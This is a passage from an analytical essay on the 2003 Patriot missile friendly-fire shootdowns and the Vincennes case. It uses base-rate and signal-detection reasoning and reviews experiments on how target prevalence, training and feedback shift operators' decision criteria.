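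A joint group of the services, the All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team, also ran large exercises to study the problem. The organizers of its 1995 exercise wanted data on how the services' systems worked together and did not set out to grade the operators. The Defense Science Board's *Report of the DSB Task Force on Combat Identification*, written before the war, recommended placing this team and a related office under a single general or admiral. There seems to be no public count of the friendly aircraft that Patriot crews "shot down" in these exercises, and calculating a false-alarm rate would also require the number of friendly flights.

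According to Hawley, a series of operational tests showed that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct this in later versions, and the information did not reach operator training or the written procedures. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Training with a more realistic share of friendly tracks would have corrected this belief only if the software had misclassified some of those tracks during practice.

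The Army assumed that operators would catch such mistakes, but Hawley found that it never tested this assumption. When human errors appeared in tests, officials often dismissed them as isolated training problems that units could fix later, and most were never addressed. Hawley's team also read the available Patriot reviews, going back to the mid-1980s, from MANPRINT, the Army program for matching weapons to the people who operate them. The team found no mention of the Vincennes case, which specialists in human error had discussed widely during those years.

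## Patriot over Iraq in 2003: nine missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties

Patriot's mission in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop tactical ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. It destroyed eight and probably the ninth, and none did any damage. In the same weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American fighter fired a missile at a Patriot battery.

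### What the ratio means

The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Dividing 41,000 by nine gives about 4,600, so the board rounded down. The ratio also leaves out the missiles that Patriot did not engage. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, a summary of a report by the Army's air and missile defense command. Counting all 23 still gives about 1,800 friendly sorties for each missile.

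In the Army's 1996 test plan, hostile aircraft outnumbered friendly ones by almost seven to one. The odds that a track was hostile were therefore about 30,000 times lower in Iraq than in that plan. The comparison is rough, because the plan's figures cover aircraft and drones while the Iraqi figure covers ballistic missiles. But under the formula for the best criterion, a crew that moved from the test to Iraq should have required evidence about 30,000 times as strong to call a track hostile, if the harm from each type of error stayed the same.

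How bad Patriot's record looks depends on what one divides by.

| Opportunities for error | Number | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US batteries | 11 | 1 in 5.5 (18%) |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Sorties multiplied by 60 fire units | 2.46 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The Army asked Hawley and his team for their study because of the 18% figure. The Defense Science Board instead considered the number of opportunities for error. It wrote that with so many flights and about 60 fire units, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could kill someone.

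Neither of the larger denominators is quite right, because not every sortie passed a battery and no battery could have watched them all. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported 54 American and allied batteries in eight countries. If only a quarter of the sorties came within range of one, Patriot shot down about one in 5,000 of those. But several batteries could each misjudge the same aircraft, and each radar observed it many times as it flew past. Two shootdowns are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate per sortie runs from one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

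Still, the first two rows of the table are consistent with each other. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and about one friendly sortie in 20,500, so a decision to fire had a likelihood ratio of about 20,500. That is roughly a thousand times the ratio for the crew in the earlier worked example. But the odds that a target was a missile started at 1 to 4,600, so after a decision to fire they were only 9 to 2. For 99% of engagements to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have had to be about one in 450,000 sorties. An exercise with 28 friendly aircraft, as in the 1996 plan, has almost no chance of revealing errors this rare.

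However, crews decided only about tracks that the software had already labeled as missiles, and real missiles made up a far higher share of these than of all air traffic. American batteries fired at ten supposed ballistic missiles, nine of them real, and at one supposed anti-radiation missile, which was a British jet. To know how far crews should have trusted the labels, one would also need the number of false labels on which they held their fire, which does not seem to be public.

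### The Tornado

Late on 22 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it slightly below 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a British Board of Inquiry.

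The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system queried the track by IFF and received no reply. The self-defense rules allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile, so they fired. In Kuwait, the software's label was in practice enough to authorize firing, unlike the label "unknown assumed enemy" on the Vincennes. The British board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

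The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The ground crew had found Mode 4 working before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The British board counted this as a contributory factor too, though the codes would have made no difference if the whole transponder had lost power.

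The missing reply could easily count against the Tornado twice, because the software had already used it and the flight profile to classify the track as a hostile missile. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification.

The crew had few other ways to check an aircraft's identity. Their battery was operating "autonomously", meaning without a direct link to headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery. The British board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, writes that the battery relied on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

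#### Criteria for the whole world's missiles

Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it started to descend. The British board concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq".

The board's reasoning also makes sense in terms of misses and false alarms. Suppose the software accepts a certain combination of speed and dive angle because a missile in some country's arsenal flies that way. If Iraq has no such missile, this criterion can't catch an Iraqi attack, but a friendly jet descending to land may still match it. Removing such criteria could have reduced false alarms without the increase in misses that commanders usually have to accept, provided that intelligence about Iraq's weapons was correct.

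The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from its air defense school, found that units knew very little about the data they used to set up Patriot's software or how those data affected the air battle. A crew that did not know how broad a category was had no particular reason to doubt a track that fell into it.

Iraq probably fired no anti-radiation missiles, though no official statement seems to settle the matter. The Army's count of Iraqi launches, as reported by the Arms Control Association, covers only ballistic and cruise missiles, and none of the 11 American engagements was against a real anti-radiation missile. Such missiles usually come from aircraft, and the Defense Science Board included no Iraqi aircraft in its ratio. If Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles, every track that Patriot classified as one was a false alarm, however closely it matched the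 criteria.

The crew could not have known this in the first days of the war. The 4,000-to-1 ratio also makes their belief look less reasonable than it was, much as the count of airliners over the Gulf did for the Vincennes crew. Their belief should have depended on how often the software falsely labeled something an anti-radiation missile, compared with how often Iraq might fire one. If false labels appeared only once or twice in the war, a crew that expected Iraq to fire one such missile could reasonably have put the odds that a label was correct near even. The crew should have given the label very little weight if false ones appeared every day.

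#### A minute to decide

The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley's figure, given earlier, was less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the first appearance of the symbol and the last chance to launch, but neither account explains the difference.

How long the crew had matters because the board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short delay might have saved the aircraft if they had a minute, but waiting would have been much riskier if they had only ten seconds, since a real missile could have destroyed the battery's radar and killed the people near it.

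The Ministry of Defence reported that Patriot training emphasized firing early and trusting the system, and Hawley later described the same emphasis. This crew was fully trained, but its training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The board listed firing doctrine and training together as one of eight groups of contributory factors.

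This finding comes closer than any other official finding to supporting the claim that skewed scenarios contributed to a shootdown. It supports the part about skill, because a crew that has seldom practiced on false alarms will be slow to recognize one. But the board did not report how many tracks in the crew's exercises were hostile, or find that the exercises had led the crew to expect an attack.

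Other officials put less emphasis on training. Caplin (2004), the British defense minister who presented the findings to Parliament, named the IFF failure, the wide criteria and the rules of engagement, but not training. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defense and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure.

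### The F-16 that fired on a battery

A day or two later, a US Air Force F-16 was searching for Iraqi air defenses when its pilot noticed that a ground radar was tracking him. He fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, and damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. Iraq itself may have fired no anti-radiation missiles at Patriot. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) dates the F-16's attack to 24 March, while Fox News' *Centcom* puts it on 25 March, south of Najaf.

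It is unclear how Patriot's software classified the F-16. Government Executive reported that the radar had mistaken it for an enemy aircraft. But a radar has to track an aircraft before anyone can identify it, so the pilot's warning alone does not show that the system had classified the F-16 as hostile.

Government Executive and StrategyPage both wrote that the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and StrategyPage added that they were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. If so, nobody was at the console, and Patriot could have launched without anyone deciding to fire. An account by Robert Riggs, a reporter who was with the battery, casts some doubt on this. In a story reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he recalled a white flash and said that everyone thought the Iraqis were attacking with mortars. Some of the "mortar fire" may have been the American missile.

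The pilot's mistake was also a false alarm. His mission was to find hostile radars, so he had good reason to expect one. But Patriot batteries had moved into Iraq with the advancing troops, which changed the mix of radars beneath him within days. Patriot radars had often locked on to friendly aircraft, according to a history by Benjamin Lambeth quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. A lock-on was therefore weak evidence of an Iraqi radar. We can learn little from the incident about how Patriot crews made decisions, since possibly none of them made one, but it shows that a pilot trained by another service could make the same kind of error from the air.

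Riggs also reported that the battery's operators had been seeing spurious targets that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles, sometimes when nothing was there. At least one crew therefore knew, about a week before the next shootdown, that a missile label could be false.

### The F/A-18

UPI (2003) reported that Navy pilot Nathan White, in his last email home, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in a sky with more than 1,000 aircraft a day. On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed his aircraft and killed him as he and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, where Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's advance.

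The batteries had moved north because of explicit threats of chemical attack, according to CNA (2018), a research organization that studies naval operations. Missing an incoming missile would therefore have been very dangerous. Iraq's short-range missiles also left little time to respond. Crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7 rocket, according to the Arms Control Association's description of the Army's report.

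#### Two batteries that agreed

Central Command's summary of its investigation appears in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile, which appeared to be heading for that battery and the unit it was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the command center ordered a launch.

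How much they should have trusted this agreement depends on whether the reports were independent. Suppose a missile report is 1,000 times as likely when there is a real missile as when there isn't, and the odds of a missile start at 1 to 4,600. One report raises the probability of a missile to about 18%, and two independent reports raise it to more than 99%. But if the same fault produced both reports, the probability stays at about 18%. The crews of two batteries that use the same equipment and software to watch the same piece of sky would need some reason to think their errors were unrelated.

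Accounts differ on what the radars detected. CNA writes that the software misclassified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile that would land in the defended area, and Hawley described it the same way in 2007. But in *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley writes that the missile track matched no real object and that investigators later traced it to electromagnetic interference. The PAC-3 interceptor carries its own seeker, which searched for the missile near the predicted point and found the F/A-18 instead.

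In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggests how a false track could arise. A radar measures distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If two similar radars are tracking the same aircraft, one may pick up the echo of the other's pulse, measure the time from the wrong starting point, and place a "ghost" target at the wrong distance. The error is half the distance light travels in the timing difference, plus half of any difference in path length. A timing difference of 100 microseconds alone would shift the ghost by 15 kilometers. If that difference grew by 10 microseconds every second, the ghost would appear to move at 1.5 kilometers a second relative to the aircraft, a plausible speed for a ballistic missile.

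Postol called this a guess, but it fits the circumstances. The Army's report said interference between the many electronic systems on the battlefield might have contributed to the shootdown of an American fighter. If two Patriot radars together produced the ghost, their batteries agreed because of that fault, and their agreement was not evidence of a missile.

The two accounts also have different implications for training. If the software misread the aircraft, a crew with more practice might have noticed that the "missile" flew like a fighter. If the track was a ghost, there was no aircraft behind it to recognize, but a crew could still have noticed friendly aircraft close to where the interceptor would go. CNA writes that an Air Force E-3C early-warning aircraft had tracked both F/A-18s and reported them as friendly, while Patriot listed them as unknown and did not link its tracks to the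 E-3C's. The operator had not been following the available information and did not examine the missile track before acting on it.

#### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had tried to make a hasty launch less likely by having crews keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode without being able to fire, which was meant to give someone a second look before each engagement.

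On 2 April the tactical director in the command center ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, he did not intend to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. CNA puts the launch a few seconds after the order.

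Central Command's summary describes an order to launch, which suggests a more deliberate decision. The difference matters for the question of expectations. If Hawley is right, the director believed there was a missile but had not yet decided that the evidence was good enough to fire. In that case, knowing what the switch did would have saved White, but a stricter decision criterion would not have unless it had also stopped the director from preparing to fire.

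An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight and argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot's fire, then barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission, so Hawley considered Patriot effectively out of the fight. The criterion for firing had gone from very liberal to almost prohibitive in less than two weeks. The change did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, but the commanders could not have counted on that.

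### Skewed training and the other explanations

The Defense Science Board warned that the incidents involved complex chains of failures and that the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes. It singled out the weakness of Mode 4, the reliance on automation, and the lack of a shared air picture. These explanations are compatible for the Tornado at least, because that shootdown required several failures at once.

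An invented example shows how they combine. Suppose that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF, that one in 1,000 of these matches the software's missile criteria near a battery, and that crews fire on half of the resulting false labels. The chance of a shootdown is then 1 in 40,000 per sortie, or about one in the whole war. Halving any of the three rates would halve the expected number of shootdowns. Better training could reduce only the last rate, but it could do so by a great deal. There is therefore no clear way to assign training a percentage of the blame, although one can still ask what better training would have prevented.

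The failures weren't fully independent either. The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked communications equipment, so its crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The British board thought this may also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes. The crew also had more reason to rely on the software because they had little to compare it with.

It is harder to separate hostile-heavy training from trust in automation, because either could make a crew fire on a false missile label. But a crew that expects most tracks to be hostile should also be suspicious of aircraft that the software has not labeled a threat, while a crew that simply trusts the software should make mistakes only when the software does. Both shootdowns followed a false missile label. By CNA's account, Patriot had first classified the two F/A-18s as unknown, and nobody fired on them while they had that label. This favors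 trust in the software as the explanation, over a general expectation of hostile aircraft.

The evidence is not decisive, because Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft and its crews would have had little authority to shoot at an unknown one, whatever they suspected. But Hawley had warned in 1992, in an unpublished paper based on research into automation, that the Army would have trouble if it relied on Patriot's automatic mode. A warrant officer on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is the only source for this conversation. Still, a prediction made 11 years ahead is better evidence than an explanation found afterward, and Hawley's did not depend on the share of hostile tracks in training.

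Trust and skewed scenarios may still be connected. If every missile label in a simulated battle belongs to a real threat, a crew that fires on the label at once is always right and a crew that hesitates scores worse, however many friendly aircraft are present. The important imbalance would then be between true and false missile labels, not between hostile and friendly tracks. This explanation fits the British board's remark about false alarms better than the simpler one about hostile and friendly tracks does. It also better fits the air defense school's complaint in September 2003 that units' focus on qualifying at Table VIII limited their ability to carry out their missions.

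*Machine Failing* (2024), a comparison of military software accidents that includes the Vincennes, instead traces the Patriot shootdowns to a disconnect between Army users and the contractors who developed the software. It argues that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. This convincingly explains why the software misidentified aircraft or interference as missiles, but it is a less convincing reason to discount the crews' training, because the British board thought that a delay by the crew would probably have saved the Tornado without any change to the software.

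A crew that knew about false labels would have been more likely to wait, but the Army did little to inform crews about them. According to the U.S. Army paper of September 2003, units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not shared information about the anomalies they saw. Riggs's operators had seen ballistic missiles appear that did not exist, but a crew elsewhere that had seen none would have had no way to learn from that experience.

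## Experiments on how often targets appear, and the misses and false alarms that follow

No public record shows what share of tracks were hostile in the exercises that the Vincennes's crew or the Patriot crews did, so it is impossible to tell from the shootdowns alone whether that share mattered. In the laboratory, psychologists can set how often targets appear and keep everything else the same. They usually call this rate "target prevalence", and their targets range from slightly enlarged disks to weapons in luggage.

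### Watching for signals before 1988

The British psychologists W. P. Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley varied how often signals appeared during practice separately from how often they appeared during the long watch that followed. They reported these experiments in 1964 and in *Influence of signal probability during pretraining on vigilance decrement* (1967). When signals were rare during the watch, people who had practiced with frequent signals showed a steeper decline in detections over time than people who had practiced with rare ones.

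The usual explanation is expectation. Someone used to frequent signals starts out ready to report them, then grows reluctant when few appear. If that is right, practice sets a watchkeeper's criterion for reporting a signal at the start of a watch, but the real signal rate begins to correct it within the same session. Psychologists still dispute why detections fall during a long watch. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, attribute the fall to a shift in the criterion.

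In *Signal Probability and Vigilance* (1969), Baddeley and Colquhoun then varied how often signals appeared during the watch itself. Five groups each did a 40-minute visual task, with a signal on 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the displays. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of such research, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and the signal was a disk slightly larger than the others. At that pace a watch had about 1,200 displays, with 24 signals at the lowest rate and more than 430 at the highest. The groups with more signals detected a larger share of them but also made more false reports. Baddeley and Colquhoun concluded that signal frequency had changed participants' criterion for reporting a signal but had little effect on their ability to tell the disks apart.

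The US Army also sponsored 14 vigilance experiments on National Guard trainees at Fort Bliss. The conditions compared included high and low signal rates. So well before 1988, the armed services had access to the idea that signal frequency affects watchkeepers. There seems to be no public evidence that either the Army or the Navy used this idea to decide how many harmless tracks to put in an exercise.

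### From 1% to 98%

Interest in the subject grew again with airport security, where weapons are very rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search artificial luggage. *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013) reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. There were hardly any false alarms.

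In a later experiment by Wolfe's group, people searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American article by one of the experimenters, reports that searchers missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags held one and 40% when 2% did. The weapons were the same in both conditions, so they were no harder to see when they were rare.

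Real threats are often rarer still, and a phone game that imitates a security checkpoint has provided data at more realistic rates. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seem to have adjusted to each item's frequency separately. If air defense crews do the same, the overall share of hostile tracks in an exercise may matter less than the hostile share among tracks that look alike.

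These experiments concern misses of rare targets, whereas a crew fresh from hostile-heavy training has the opposite problem. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, ran an experiment in which 98% of the simulated bags contained a target. People made more false alarms but did not report targets any faster, which counts against the idea that they had simply fallen into a rhythm of saying "yes". Schneier (2010) brought this experiment to the notice of security specialists in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. In a second experiment, prevalence gradually rose and fell, and people's criterion for reporting a target followed it while their sensitivity stayed about the same.

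*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1–30%) and a medium one (40–60%). People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence. If criteria follow a normal curve, the average person searching at medium prevalence was more willing to report a target than about 96% of those searching at low prevalence. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably differ.

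The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, and more than half of about 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion. Even half the estimated shift would be large. The analysis provides no direct evidence about what happens above 60%, where many air defense exercises probably lie, and the other evidence for that range is much thinner.

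In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when these were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A criterion makes little difference when the evidence is clear, so a crew's expectations probably matter most for ambiguous tracks.

### A shifted criterion or an earlier end to the search

Someone who checks a bag judges whether each object they look at is a weapon and decides when to stop looking. In Wolfe and Van Wert's model, prevalence affects both decisions. When weapons are rare, people demand more evidence before they call an object a weapon, and they give up sooner on bags in which they have found nothing. Both effects reverse when weapons are common.

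Quitting a search early can cause a miss but not a false alarm, because a person who stops looking reports nothing. It could affect an operator who scans a crowded screen for new tracks. Once a track has a number and the officers are discussing what it is, nobody has to search for it, so the criterion is the relevant mechanism. An officer might still stop examining the evidence too soon, for instance by not rechecking the IFF replies, but search experiments do not measure that.

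People's criterion for reporting a target can shift even when they don't have to search for it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, point out that older vigilance studies and their own pilot experiments found the prevalence effect when people judged one object at a time. Radar tracks move, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes misses of rare targets in moving displays to how much evidence people require before they report a target.

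*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* gives a reason for caution, because the frequency of targets had no effect on false alarms when participants watched a display continuously instead of judging one picture after another. In an ordinary experiment, a person who is unsure about a picture can guess "yes" because most pictures so far have contained a target. Someone waiting for a target to appear does not have to answer at any particular moment, and so has less occasion to guess.

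Most of the time, an air defense watch resembles this continuous task. It becomes more like a single trial when an unresolved track approaches and the captain has to decide before it reaches a certain range. A crew could therefore watch hundreds of ordinary flights without a false alarm and still rely heavily on expectation when forced to decide.

People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence, and concluded that mind wandering was the main cause of misses at low prevalence. That would be a serious problem on a quiet radar watch, but it cannot explain why a crew paying close attention to a harmless aircraft decides that it is hostile.

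### Practice at one rate, use at another

Madhavan and colleagues came closest to studying a crew that trains on one mix of targets and non-targets and serves in another. In their first study, 36 students looked for potential weapons (sharp glass objects and metal tools) in X-ray images of bags. During training, a weapon appeared in every bag for one group, and in half or a fifth of the bags for the others. After 400 training bags, everyone took the same test, in which a fifth of the bags contained a weapon. Nobody told the students these rates.

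Participants clicked on the weapon if they saw one and otherwise let the four seconds run out, so, as in air defense, they had to act only if they thought they had found a threat. They then learned whether they had been right. A second study changed the weapons between training and test.

| Training bags with a weapon | False alarms in the test, same weapons | False alarms in the test, new weapons |
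|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 42% |
| 50% | 4% | 19% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% |

With the same weapons, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but they ran in the expected direction and each group had only 12 students, so a small effect remains possible. With new weapons, the effect was large. At these rates, a test of 100 bags, 80 of them harmless, would produce about 34, 15 and 2 false alarms in the three groups. Even if the first group had found all 20 weapons, most of its alarms would have been false.

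By the end of training, the students in the 50% group raised false alarms on only 2% of harmless bags. Expecting a weapon in every other bag apparently did little harm when they knew what the weapons looked like, but mattered much more when they did not. The Vincennes's crew had a similar difficulty. They had practiced against other kinds of attack, but on 3 July they feared an attack by an F-14, and Carlson knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship.

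Suppose the whole difference between 2% and 42% came from a lower criterion. On a normal curve, the criterion would have dropped by 1.85 standard deviations. In the earlier example of 10 attackers among 10,000 tracks, the same shift would raise a crew's false alarms from 12 to about 1,200. This is only an illustration, because students varied widely around the averages and nobody has measured such a shift in a crew.

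The students who saw a weapon in every training bag may have raised so many false alarms because they learned to expect a weapon, or because they saw no harmless bags and never learned what one looks like. The 50% group had seen 200 harmless bags, so its 19% false-alarm rate is better evidence that expectation itself matters. A third study gave every group 100 weapons in training, and the 100% group still raised more false alarms, which rules out the number of weapons as the explanation but not the lack of harmless bags.

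Practice on harmless objects seems to help with both problems. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* compared people trained on targets with people trained on ordinary contents. Each group tended to report the kind of item it had trained on, and those trained on ordinary contents raised fewer false alarms but found fewer targets. Another group, whose training gave ordinary contents at least as much weight as targets, found about as many targets as the group trained on targets and raised fewer false alarms. This supports Fogarty's recommendation to include airliners in exercises and suggests that doing so need not make crews worse at stopping attackers.

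How far a habit carries over also depends on how much the two settings look alike. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, mixed two searches. Targets appeared 10%, 50% or 90% of the time in one search and always 50% of the time in the other. The frequency of targets in the first search affected performance in the second only if the items looked similar. Patriot crews fought their simulated battles on the equipment they would use in war. That realism helps crews learn the controls, but this evidence suggests it also helps a criterion learned in the simulation carry over.

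### Bursts of frequent targets

Attempts to help screeners find rare weapons are further evidence of carryover. Wolfe and others tried several remedies in 2007, including slower responses and pairs of people working together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. That remedy put short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. People then found more of the rare targets, but they also raised more false alarms.

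Wolfe and colleagues tried this on 125 newly trained airport screeners in 2013, as part of the screeners' final evaluation. In the first three blocks of simulated bags, at most 5% contained a threat, and the trainees received no feedback. In the fourth block, half the bags contained a threat, and the trainees received full feedback. The fifth block returned to a low rate without feedback. As expected, the trainees found more threats in the fourth block than in the first three. They also did better in the fifth block than in the first three, and their criterion was more liberal, meaning they were more willing to report a threat.

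Hostile-heavy training followed by a quiet deployment is structured much like the experiments with bursts. A crew sees frequent attackers and gets feedback in its exercises, then watches mostly harmless traffic with little feedback. Caruso and colleagues argue that the bursts worked because people got feedback only during them, and so relied on them to judge how common targets were overall.

Accepting more false alarms to reduce misses makes sense at an airport, because a false alarm usually means a few minutes spent opening a bag. The table in the opening section gives a rough idea of the same tradeoff in air defense. If a crew lowers its criterion from the level that is best when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm to the level that is best when a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it catches about one more attacker in ten but raises about 400 more false alarms over 10,000 tracks. That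 might be acceptable if a false alarm led only to a radio challenge, but not if even a few led to a missile launch.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, describes a milder remedy. The experimenters scattered occasional known targets through the search, instead of concentrating frequent targets in a burst, and gave feedback on them. This reduced misses, mainly of the kind of target they had scattered. An air defense unit could try this with harmless tracks by inserting a simulated airliner into a quiet watch and telling the crew afterward what it was. Nobody seems to have published a test of this. If the benefit is as narrow as it was for targets, an instructor would need many kinds of harmless track, including aircraft off their route or with a broken transponder.

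### What happens without feedback

People sometimes become less strict about what counts as a target when targets become rare. In 2018 Levari and colleagues had people judge whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. According to Lyu and colleagues, the share of dots from the blue half fell gradually from 50% to 6%, and people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. Levari and colleagues called this widening of the category prevalence-induced concept change.

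Lyu and colleagues found that feedback largely explains the contradiction. They recruited 60 people online, kept 51 for the analysis, and lowered the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People became stricter about calling a dot blue when they learned after each one whether they had been right, and looser when they did not. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are calling fewer dots blue, and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

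When an aircraft turned away after a challenge, the crew of an American ship in the Gulf could not tell whether it had ever meant to attack. With such uncertain feedback, a quiet month might have made a crew readier to see a threat in ambiguous behavior. If so, that readiness could have contributed to the Vincennes's error even if the ship's exercises had contained a realistic mix of aircraft.

This explanation is speculative, and experiments closer to real work give it only weak support. Caruso and colleagues describe recent studies where people searched for road hazards or cancerous blood cells. When people got no feedback, making targets rare did not reliably make them more or less willing to report one. In the blood cell study, this was true of both experts and novices.

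That result may be more worrying for a crew coming from hostile-heavy exercises than a shift in either direction, because it suggests that long exposure to harmless traffic may not correct a criterion if nobody tells the crew which of their suspicions were wrong. Lyu and colleagues found something similar in a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes. People who had just learned a strict criterion, with feedback at low prevalence, kept it in the next part, when the feedback stopped. A liberal criterion might persist in the same way, but the experiment did not test that.

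In a mammography experiment by Kunar and others, cited by Caruso and colleagues, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare. The Navy's emphasis on the Stark attack before July 1988 may have had a similar effect.

Experiments give little support for telling people the true base rate as a solution. Levari and colleagues found that concept change occurred even when they warned people about it and paid them to resist it. Lau and Huang titled their 2010 study of visual search *The prevalence effect is determined by past experience, not future prospects*. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after each answer enlarged the shift, but summaries after each block had no reliable effect. They suggest that people learn their criterion without being aware of it. Their evidence on summaries is weak because it comes from six comparisons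 in one publication.

Telling operators that almost every aircraft is friendly may therefore do little if they label tracks quickly and by habit. It could do more for a captain who has a few minutes to decide and an adviser to remind him of the figures, but none of these experiments tested slow, deliberate decisions.

### When firing becomes a habit

In most of these experiments, a false alarm means that someone wrongly believed a target was present. People may also fire at a target they could have recognized as friendly, because they have fired so often that they cannot stop in time.

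In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), Wilson, Helton and colleagues had participants carry guns that emitted infrared light and confront research assistants who played friends or foes. When foes made up a larger share of the people they met, participants fired at foes faster and shot more friends. The participants who fired at foes fastest were also the most likely to hit friends. Only about 20 people took part in the two experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

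A much larger computer experiment that used no guns found the same pattern. Researchers assigned 406 people to one of ten conditions, in which between 50% and 100% of the stimuli called for a key press. As that share rose, people responded faster and missed fewer of these stimuli, but pressed the key more often when they should have held back. The researchers found that a shift in criterion could account for this. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, because a person who has decided in advance to fire at nearly everything also fires quickly.

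A further experiment suggests that letting people correct their previous answer can remedy errors of habit. Madhavan and colleagues report that when Fleck and Mitroff allowed this in a search for rare targets, people corrected many of their misses, which means they had seen the target but answered "no" too quickly.

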